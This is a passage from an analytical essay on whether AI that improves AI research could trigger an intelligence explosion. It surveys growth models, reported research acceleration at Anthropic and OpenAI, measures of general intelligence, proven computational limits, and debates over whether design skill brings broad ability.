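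None of this makes the inductive step much safer to ignore, because superintelligence does not require infinite growth. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year. But Ord's analysis limits what anyone can infer from a short period of rapid growth. If A grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on, it would stay finite on every date, though many readers of the economic models would conclude from the first three months that it was heading for infinity. Ord argues that, in general, returns measured over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve.

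### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli's model separates the number of AI researchers from their quality. It treats AI research as many tasks, on which AI can improve in two ways. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work AI does on the tasks it can do per unit of computing power. The model holds chips and the number of human researchers fixed.

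If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit the overall speedup. Thorstad expects this kind of bottleneck, where speeding up nine-tenths of the work makes the whole at most ten times as fast. Under Tadepalli's main assumptions, where extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another, the limit is much higher, at about 370 times.

If only capability improves, AI can do more and more of the tasks, but the laboratory has to spread the same chips over all of them. The AI workforce becomes more skilled but no larger, while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows down again.

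An explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress, and extra progress of one kind cannot make up for too little of the other. Let η (eta) be the percentage by which efficiency rises when the general level of AI technology rises by 1 per cent, and let μ (mu) be the percentage by which the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks with the same rise. σ (sigma), which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well one task can substitute for another. The table gives the two conditions, with λ and β defined as before. Dividing the left side of each condition by the right gives a return, which must exceed 1.

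| | Efficiency | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for an explosion | λη > β | λμ > (1 − σ)β |
| Estimated return | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 95% interval | 0.45–2.52 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Share of simulations above 1 | 56% | 85% |

The estimate for efficiency compares two growth rates. Each year, AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient, while the research staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. Efficiency has grown only slightly faster than research effort, so the return is barely above 1.

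The estimate for capability is less direct. It starts from METR's *time horizon*, the time a skilled human needs for a task that an AI has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software rather than more training compute. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before.

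He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that span the published evidence. In 49 per cent of them, both returns exceeded 1. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from a period when AI did little of the research. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations, which makes it the more likely obstacle. The evidence on efficiency is also the weakest, since published estimates of its growth differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

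The return on capability looks safe, but the evidence for it is thin. The estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks comes from only 15 test tasks of more than four hours. The model also rests on the assumption that an AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. In OpenAI's own laboratory, agents' success varied greatly with the kind of work. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues likewise failed because of bad judgement, not task length.

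The time horizon itself may also exaggerate progress on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that from June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that agents could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's tests predicted. Other things being equal, the return on capability would fall below 1 if the horizon doubled about every 15 months instead of every 131 days.

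Tadepalli's model leaves out three things that could change the answer. It omits experiments' need for computing power, which could prevent an explosion. It treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely a more efficient worker, so it cannot represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. It also assumes that some tasks always remain for humans, so it does not describe what would happen if AI took over all of them.

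Capability here also means capability at AI research. When a simulation produces an intelligence explosion, AI becomes enormously productive at designing AI, but the model doesn't cover whether it gains any other abilities.

### Will research run out of chips?

Experiments may be the most serious omission. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu ask how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. More thought can save some compute, because a careful researcher discards bad ideas early and tests the rest on a small scale. The question is whether this still works with a thousand times as much thought and the same amount of compute.

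Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily thinking can replace compute. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. An explosion is then possible if λ exceeds β, the condition already given. If it is below 1, they are complements, like bakers and flour, and the amount of compute caps research output. An explosion would then require ideas to get *easier* to find as AI advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because if it were true, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI.

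They estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests compute can substitute for researchers. The estimate was 2.58, well above 1.

But leading models also grew much larger, so each realistic experiment needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments. The two estimates support opposite forecasts, and Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which is right.

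The data cannot settle the matter. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, even though their second calculation depends on that number. The more optimistic estimate is also fragile. It dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

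Small experiments might relieve the compute bottleneck. If researchers can predict how an idea will work in a large model from a test one-thousandth the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. But a fixed advantage only postpones the bottleneck. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments.

Researchers disagree about this as well. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews, more often than data did. Some interviewees described it as an engineering problem that companies would solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path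 to automated research, and academics were more sceptical of an explosion. Company researchers attributed this difference to having seen confident objections fail, while academics attributed it to companies' need to impress investors.

OpenAI has since provided a little evidence from inside the laboratories by asking its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. So in late 2026 these researchers still valued AI labour enough to say they would give up a large share of their compute for it. These are opinions about the present amount of AI labour, and we can't infer from them how much the next thousandfold increase would be worth. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October, and the heaviest users'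 agents cost $23,000 a day or more.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The most direct measurement of compounding comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times.

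Much of the evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that figure very uncertain.

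This is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI development, but weaker evidence for the kind of self-amplification the argument needs. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. People still choose the direction of the work. A doubling of speed is consistent with the early part of Ord's second phase, but also with a single large gain from good coding assistants. To tell these apart, METR would need to see whether each further improvement in the models increases speed again.

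METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But the estimate may prove too low for the coming year if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress within 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review.

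In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model gave a much higher average estimate, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and writing code 12 times as fast does not make a company develop models 12 times as fast. The gap between 12 and 2 is roughly what we would expect if other work, such as waiting for experiments, had become the bottleneck, but the polls are too unreliable to prove it.

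Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the acceleration is clearest in models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the internal models raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9 times. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, including its analysis of bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster.

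### OpenAI's record of prediction errors

Later in November, OpenAI published a different kind of measurement. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain the model is about text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

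OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. Recent models are below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the loss began to fall much more steeply in 2026.

The contrast with earlier years is partly due to a slow start. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. AI improved greatly in that time, but mostly through training that came after the prediction stage and taught models to reason at length, and perplexity doesn't measure those gains. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts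 this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data.

For the inductive step, the cause of the acceleration matters more than the exact speed. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. If that is right, most of the steep fall in 2026 did not come from AI improving AI, and the record is weaker evidence of self-amplification than the doubling METR found at Anthropic. OpenAI does expect the loop to strengthen, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in this stage of training could begin as soon as 2027.

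Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so it is hard to say how large the recent gains are or whether they could be the start of a long acceleration. If the lowest possible loss is 0, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 16 per cent of the loss that could be removed. If it is 0.6, the fall removed nearly half, and the curve will have to flatten soon.

### Which abilities are speeding up?

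These measurements cover only some of AI's abilities. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR's finding about Anthropic concerns "well specified tasks". These are the tasks on which a computer can most easily score a model during training. OpenAI calculated its models' losses on unseen parts of its own code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that perplexity does not translate directly into performance at particular tasks. A company could double its speed on both measures without its models getting any better at winning someone's trust or planning a campaign.

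Time horizons have the same limitation. Ord points out that METR's measure could in principle go to infinity, but this would mean only that an AI never failed at the kinds of computer task in the test. The AI might still learn slowly from experience or lack originality, which the test does not measure.

One sign suggests that AI progress is already accelerating unevenly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for a change of pace in four measures of AI progress, and found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time that developers introduced reasoning models. But an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, rose at a constant rate throughout. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent training has not concentrated on working under such tight restrictions. If so, faster progress in the skills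 that developers trained for did not spread by itself to a neighbouring skill, even within programming.

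## Can one system be both faster and better at everything?

People who accept the inductive step expect it to lead to a machine that surpasses humans in every way, including speed. Fast growth in design ability can produce such a machine only if a single system can have all these abilities at once and each ability can be improved beyond the human level.

### What speed can and cannot buy

One team of AI systems can outdo another by thinking faster, thinking better, or having more members. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so either could explode without the other. In a footnote, he adds a third possibility from Solomonoff, a "population explosion" in the number of AI researchers.

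Chalmers then combines gains in speed with gains in intelligence. Suppose each generation needs two years of its own thinking time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Infinitely many generations would fit into four years, as in Solomonoff's example of faster computers, but speed would soon grow far more than intelligence. After ten generations, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast as the first but only 2.6 times as intelligent, and the tenth generation would have to be built in a day and a half. A hundredfold gain in intelligence would take 49 generations, and the last would have to be built in about a fifth of a microsecond. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the series somewhere. If it stopped early, the result would be a machine much faster than people but only somewhat more intelligent.

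Such a machine would still be formidable. At a thousand times human speed, it could do a year's thinking in under nine hours. But a drug trial that follows patients for six months would still take six months, during which the machine could do five centuries' worth of thinking.

Hutter shows that the effect of extra speed depends on what speeds up. If a virtual world and its inhabitants all run twice as fast, the only change they notice is that the outside world seems slower. If only the surroundings speed up, an agent gets more information for each action but has less time to think about it. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation. Its decisions should improve, but the amount of information it has may limit how much. An AI that thinks very fast in the ordinary world has this problem, because it gets only months of new evidence for centuries of thinking.

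Extra thinking time also helps some thinkers more than others. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises an objection by Toby Walsh that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. A simple program that searches every line of play, however, would play perfectly if given enough time. Hutter notes that many AI methods give better answers the longer they run, but that on realistic learning problems they tend to level off below the best possible answer. Speed can therefore replace quality only where a thinker would eventually come across the right idea and recognise it.

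Adding more copies has a similar limitation, because each copy is only as intelligent as before. Hutter expects a larger society to produce more inventions per year, and observes that an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But he sees no clear sign that decisions get more intelligent as more individuals take part.

Improving quality can also reduce speed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are better at mathematics than earlier models but take longer to reply. Judging whether one system is better than another in every way therefore requires comparing their speed separately from the quality of their answers.

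### Better at every task, or better on average?

One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. A higher average is a much weaker achievement, as these invented scores show:

| | Writing code | Diagnosing illness | Negotiating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| New system | 90 | 70 | 50 | 70 |

The new system has the higher average but negotiates worse, so it does not dominate the old one. The average also depends on how much weight each task gets. If coding and diagnosis have equal weight, the new system has the higher average only when negotiating gets less than two-thirds of the total. A software company and a foreign ministry could look at the same scores and disagree about which system is better.

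If one system dominates the other, it has the higher average under any weights that give every task some importance. If neither dominates, some weights favour each system. So dominance is the only meaning of "better in every way" that does not depend on which tasks people care about. It can include speed too, if we count diagnosis within a minute and diagnosis after a day's thought as two tasks.

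Dominance gets harder to achieve as the list of tasks grows. Suppose that a new generation has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a decline on any one task, and that the tasks are independent. Its chance of avoiding a decline on every one of a hundred tasks is then only 37 per cent, and the chance that ten generations in a row do so is about 1 in 23,000. Real abilities are not independent, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show how much people assume when they say that each generation will be better than the last in every way.

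The argument's conclusion requires only that the final machine be better than people at everything, so a machine can be worse than its predecessor at some tasks. For example, if people score 40 at negotiating, successive machines could score 60, 50, 55 and 45, and all of them would still negotiate better than people.

### An average over all possible environments

The best-known attempt to measure intelligence in general is an average. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a job. The score of an agent π is:

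Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment that needs a program ten bits longer than another's counts about a thousandth as much.

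An agent with a higher total score can still do worse in some environments. Suppose agent A scores 1 in an environment of 10 bits, where agent B scores 0.9. A would still have the higher total if it scored 0 and B scored 1 in a hundred different environments of 20 bits.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need unlimited computing power, has the highest possible score, but even it does not dominate every other agent. For any two agents that would act differently in some situation, we can describe an environment that puts both in that situation and rewards only what the first one does, and another that rewards only what the second one does. Each agent beats the other in at least one environment, so across all possible environments no agent dominates any agent that behaves differently.

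The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The measure is hard to use, too. Legg and Veness explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that a computer can approach an agent's exact score only in the limit, so building a practical test is not straightforward. This makes it hard to check whether this year's language models have a higher Υ than last year's.

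### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems* are results about what happens when we give all logically possible problems equal weight. David Wolpert published a version for learning in 1996. In its simplest form, a learner sees the correct labels for some members of a finite set and has to predict the rest, choosing from m possible labels. If we average over every possible labelling of the unseen members, with equal weight, every learning method gets exactly 1/m of them right.

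Suppose a doctor has three new patients, each of whom is either healthy or ill. There are eight possible combinations. If the doctor predicts that all three are ill, each prediction is right in four of the eight combinations, for a total of 12 correct predictions out of 24. Any other set of predictions also gets 12 out of 24, whether it comes from years of training or from tossing a coin.

No machine can therefore predict better than people across all logically possible problems. But people predict no better than mice or coin flips by this standard either, so anyone who uses the theorem to argue that AI cannot surpass people must also conclude that people cannot surpass mice.

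Almost all logically possible problems have no pattern to learn. For example, there are 2^1000 ways to label a thousand patients as healthy or ill, and fewer than one in 10^30 of them has a description more than 100 bits shorter than the full list of labels. Real problems are the rare kind that do have patterns, such as people with similar symptoms often having similar illnesses. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real learning problems share a great deal of structure, and that the patterns neural networks learn most readily fit this structure well. A single system could therefore be better than people at all real problems. The No Free Lunch theorem does not rule this out, but it gives no reason to expect it.

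### Limits that no designer can pass

Even problems with plenty of structure can have limits, and one was recently proved for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in neural networks. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the schoolbook way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Cutting larger matrices into blocks and multiplying them the same way takes about n^2.81 operations. For two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, the schoolbook method takes 1.07 billion multiplications and Strassen's takes 282 million, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

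The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that the number of steps needed to multiply two large n × n matrices can approach. By 2026, researchers had proved that it is at most about 2.3712, as Pass (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. That October, OpenAI's model proved that it is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof did not construct the algorithms, but Pass soon did. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) gave a proof that works in every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules of arithmetic.

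On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent cannot be lower than 9/4 either. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* explains that the proof starts with a circuit that sorts a list and checks neighbouring items for repeats. If the exponent were below 9/4, many such circuits could be compressed into one with fewer parts than the job requires. Complexity researcher Scott Aaronson was surprised that anyone could prove a limit above 2, the obvious minimum for a grid with n^2 entries. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the exponent, which rules out a rival claim from September that it is 2.

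If we double the number of rows and columns in two square matrices, the work of multiplying them grows eightfold with the schoolbook method and sevenfold with Strassen's. The proven limit is about 4.76-fold, and no designer, however intelligent, can find an exact method whose work keeps growing more slowly than that.

This still leaves a lot of room for improvement. OpenAI's paper also derives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for each matrix size, though Lean has not checked that part. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices the minimum is about 3 million, so a better method might reduce Strassen's count by a factor of up to 95. Nobody knows a practical method that comes close. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because the constants in its operation count are enormous, and NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* notes that the discovery will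 not suddenly make today's AI tools faster. IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* points out that speed in practice also depends on memory, hardware and how much work a computer can do in parallel. An AI designer could improve all of these, settle for approximate answers, or design networks that need fewer multiplications.

Some operations leave less room for improvement. The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. For N samples, the classic fast method takes about N × log N steps. OpenAI has proved that no circuit of the standard kind can do better than about N × √(log N). For a million samples, log N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so, ignoring constants, even a perfect designer could make this operation only four or five times as fast.

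Only proven limits justify this confidence. Experts widely believed that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least about n × log n steps, but in October OpenAI's model found a slightly faster method. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) includes the comment that very few people would have predicted this. Later that month, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI released a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Hundreds of papers had relied on this assumption that certain problems are too hard to solve quickly.

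### Trade-offs, and tools that soften them

A limit can also force a choice between two virtues. Suppose that someone hands you matrices A, B and C and asks whether A × B = C. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products*, shows that a method that is always right needs about n^2.25 steps, as many as doing the multiplication. A test by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds needs only about n^2:

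1. Choose a column, r, of n random 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and compare the two answers.

Each step of Freivalds' test is fast because it multiplies a matrix by one column rather than by a whole matrix. A correct C always passes, and a wrong one passes with a probability of at most one half. When the matrices are large, no checker can be both as fast as Freivalds' test and always correct. But repeating the test twenty times reduces the chance of missing an error to less than one in a million.

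Generality can conflict with efficiency in a similar way. Hutter observes that Deep Blue may have been the best chess player on Earth but could do nothing else, whereas people and other higher animals cope with a wide range of environments. A general system carries many abilities it does not need for a given task. A pocket calculator, for example, adds two numbers using a tiny fraction of the energy a large language model uses.

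A general system can avoid much of this disadvantage by calling specialist tools. If it recognises a chess position and passes it to a chess program, it plays as well as the program, apart from a short delay. With enough tools, it could come close to the best specialist at every task on a list. This makes Chalmers's "offshoots" more useful to the argument, because a designer can consult a separate offshoot for each ability.

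The general system will always be slightly slower than the specialist it calls, so it can't be both faster and better than every specialist machine. This hardly matters for the comparison with people, who are much slower than either. A bigger problem is that some jobs can't be neatly divided among specialists. Persuading a frightened patient to accept an operation takes medical knowledge and tact in the same sentence, and a medical program and a negotiating program may not be able to produce that sentence by taking turns.

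The system also needs enough judgement to use its tools' output. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested lacked that judgement when AI reviewers criticised their papers. People can use tools too. A person who copies a chess program's moves plays as well as an AI that calls the same program, so tools give a machine an advantage only if people lack them or use them less well.

### A ceiling on one task is not a ceiling on the rest

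A machine dominates people if it is at least as good as they are at every task and better at one or more. It can therefore dominate them even if both play tic-tac-toe perfectly and always tie. Such ceilings on performance make "better at everything" literally false, but they do little to weaken the claim that machines could be vastly superior overall.

A ceiling on one task could also limit other abilities that depend on it, as every ability of a neural network depends on matrix multiplication. But a ceiling on matrix multiplication limits only how efficiently a machine can do its arithmetic, and a better design can still make better use of the results. Deep Rybka 3, for example, played stronger chess than Deep Blue on less computing power because it was better designed.

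If we rate a machine by its lowest score on any task, one task with a ceiling will stop the rating from rising without limit, even if the machine keeps improving enormously at everything else. A single rating for all abilities should therefore leave out tasks that people already do about as well as possible.

How many such tasks there are is uncertain. Hutter sees no good argument that people are near the top of the scale of possible intelligence. He doubts that they are close to the best possible at achieving their goals, but says he can't rule it out. The universe might contain just enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not enough to build a perfect Go player, so in Go there is probably room for better play than anyone will ever see.

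In mathematics, at least, one system has turned out to be both faster and much better than people. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's October release resolved 90 of the 500 most important open problems, by one count, with each solution taking about three hours of computing on average. People had failed to solve many of these problems for decades.

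## Why would skill at designing AI bring skill at anything else?

OpenAI's model can outdo mathematicians without being any better than they are at running an election campaign. No law of logic or computation stops one system from excelling at both, but we still need a reason to expect that a system that gets better at designing AI will get better at campaigning too. Defenders of the inductive step can offer three:

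- **Shared ability.** One general ability lies behind every skill, so whatever makes a system a better designer makes it better at the rest.
- **Broad work.** AI research draws on so many skills that a system that masters it must already be broad.
- **Building what is missing.** A good enough designer can give itself, or a successor, any skill it lacks.

These reasons lead to different predictions. Suppose an AI is excellent at designing neural networks, but nobody has trained it to negotiate. If all skills share a general ability, it should negotiate well at the first attempt. If its breadth comes from the demands of research, it should negotiate about as well as research requires, which may be only well enough to persuade a colleague to share computing time. If designers build the skills they lack, it may negotiate badly until somebody decides to train a negotiator, and then improve quickly.

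### A general ability behind every skill

Humans are the usual example of general ability. Bostrom claims that people came to dominate the Earth because they have a slightly larger set of mental faculties than other animals. Our ancestors were not selected for skill at calculus or spaceflight, yet the abilities they evolved were enough for both. If training an AI to do research produces similarly general abilities, the AI will gain other skills without extra training.

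*Superintelligence 8*, the online reading group's guide to this part of Bostrom's book, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis's objection that brains had already grown far more before humans appeared, without bringing comparable power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since elephants have much larger brains than mice but have not built cities.

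Members of the group suggested that people owe their success to their skill at storing and passing on knowledge, which need not be the same as general intelligence. People 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as ours but could not build an engine or cure an infection. If breadth comes from accumulated knowledge, a language model gets its breadth from training on what people have written, whether or not it is good at designing AI. Design ability and other abilities could then rise together for years, because both depend on the training data, but stop rising together once models improved mainly by practising AI research.

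Defining intelligence as broad ability doesn't show that skill at designing AI brings other skills. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) adopt Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which includes breadth, but a system that has only become better at designing AI may not have become more intelligent in this sense.

Psychologists have better evidence for a general human ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many researchers explain this by a general factor called g. The economist Robin Hanson points out that the same pattern would appear if the brain consisted of separate modules that varied independently, because most tasks use many modules. Suppose there are 100 modules, and every task depends equally on a random 60 of them. Any two tasks will share 36 modules on average, so people's scores will have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6, even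 though nobody in this example has a general ability.

If there is a true general ability, a designer can raise every skill with a single improvement. With 100 independent modules, improving one by a standard deviation raises scores on the tasks that use it by only 0.13 standard deviations and does nothing for the other 40 per cent of tasks. So even if the scores of AI systems rise together, we cannot conclude that there is a single ability to improve. Chalmers also warns that abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines, although he adds that the argument needs only one type of machine in which they do.

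### A theory of being better

Hanson turned this doubt into a parody called *The Betterness Explosion*, which Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, dates to June 2011. In it, someone discovers a general theory of how to make things better and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and also to improve the theory. After a few rounds, they are so much better than everybody else that they can take over the world.

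The story sounds silly because "better" does not name a single thing a theory could describe. A better cup of tea and a better investment have little in common except that we prefer them. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is much the same, a name for being good at many mental tasks. He allows that someone might find a theory of intelligence but doubts it would give them much power.

One reader replied that the comparison is unfair. No single mechanism makes both tea and cars better, but a single mechanism could well support all kinds of intelligent behaviour, and improving it would improve them all. Learning is a plausible candidate, since a system that learned more from every example should get better at chess, law and cookery. This is a good answer to the parody, but it shows only that a common mechanism is possible.

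After reading Bostrom's book, Hanson gave a fuller argument against expecting an intelligence explosion. He accepts that machines will eventually surpass people at nearly every mental task, but he doubts that a single small project could go from weaker than one person to stronger than the rest of the world in a few weeks. He expects a broadly capable system to need thousands of good modules, and a system that innovates broadly to need better versions of all of them. Software that works in one setting often fails in another, so programmers spend much of their effort making slightly different versions of modules they already have. He thinks learning is no exception, because getting much better at it means getting better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

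Hanson does not expect a new overall design to make an AI better at everything, either. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a later version of the argument, which compares brains to cities, where many good details matter more than the overall plan. Hanson also imagines a blacksmith in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and expects to forge one in his workshop, when industry actually needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

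Hanson argues against a sudden intelligence explosion in one place, but his argument also bears on whether skill at designing AI correlates with other skills. If he is right, a better designer has to do much of the work separately for each ability. Other skills could still follow, but slowly, and only where someone thought the work worth doing.

A reader objected that great improvements sometimes come from rearranging what already exists. The shipping container, for example, transformed world trade although ships, lorries and ports were not new. This is a fair point against Hanson, because it shows that one idea can bring a large gain without many new parts. But the gain was in one field and did not extend to others, such as surgery.

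Language models are a more serious problem for Hanson's argument. They seem to contain a vast number of separate skills, as he expected, but developers did not build those skills one by one. A single training procedure, applied to a large share of what people have written, produced programs that can translate, write code and explain a diagnosis. Hanson allowed for one exception to his argument, in which a great deal of intelligence moves from people to machines at once. He was thinking of computer copies of human brains, but training on human writing looks like a partial case of that exception.

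Even so, the breadth came largely from the data. In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski observed that AI was succeeding more because developers fed huge amounts of data into fairly simple networks than because of radical advances in algorithms. A better designer might get more out of the same data, but it can't expect to gain breadth as easily in skills that people have never written down, or at levels of skill that no person has reached.

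### One word with several meanings

James Fodor, in a critique of Bostrom's book, argues that the word "intelligence" obscures the gap between designing AI and doing everything else, because Bostrom uses it in two senses. Bostrom reasons that a machine more intelligent than people will be better at designing AI, since that is one of the mental tasks people perform. In this step, intelligence means the whole range of human mental abilities. He then reasons that the machine's intelligence will grow at a rate that depends on how much it already has, which requires intelligence to be a single quantity.

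Fodor thinks neither meaning of "intelligence" supports both steps. If intelligence is a range of separate abilities, there is no single number to put into the growth equation. If it is a single quantity, like IQ, a machine could have a lot of it and still be useless at designing AI. Elsewhere, Fodor says Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, and doubts that this skill alone would let a machine master language or manipulate people.

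Bostrom acknowledges that if we learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. It might have no more general intelligence than an ordinary adult, or even less, and just contain special programs for solving the puzzles in IQ tests.

In the discussion that followed, one reader defended Bostrom by assuming, as Good did, a machine that is better than people at every mental task, including improving any ability. This is a reasonable defence of Good's version of the argument, but it does not support a version that assumes only skill at AI design.

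Fodor replied that being able to improve an ability may have nothing to do with having it. You can be good at designing chess programs and bad at chess. That is true, and it weakens the case for a single self-reinforcing quantity. But it also supports the claim that skill at designing AI can lead to other skills. If a poor chess player can build a champion program, an AI that negotiates badly may be able to build a superb negotiator.

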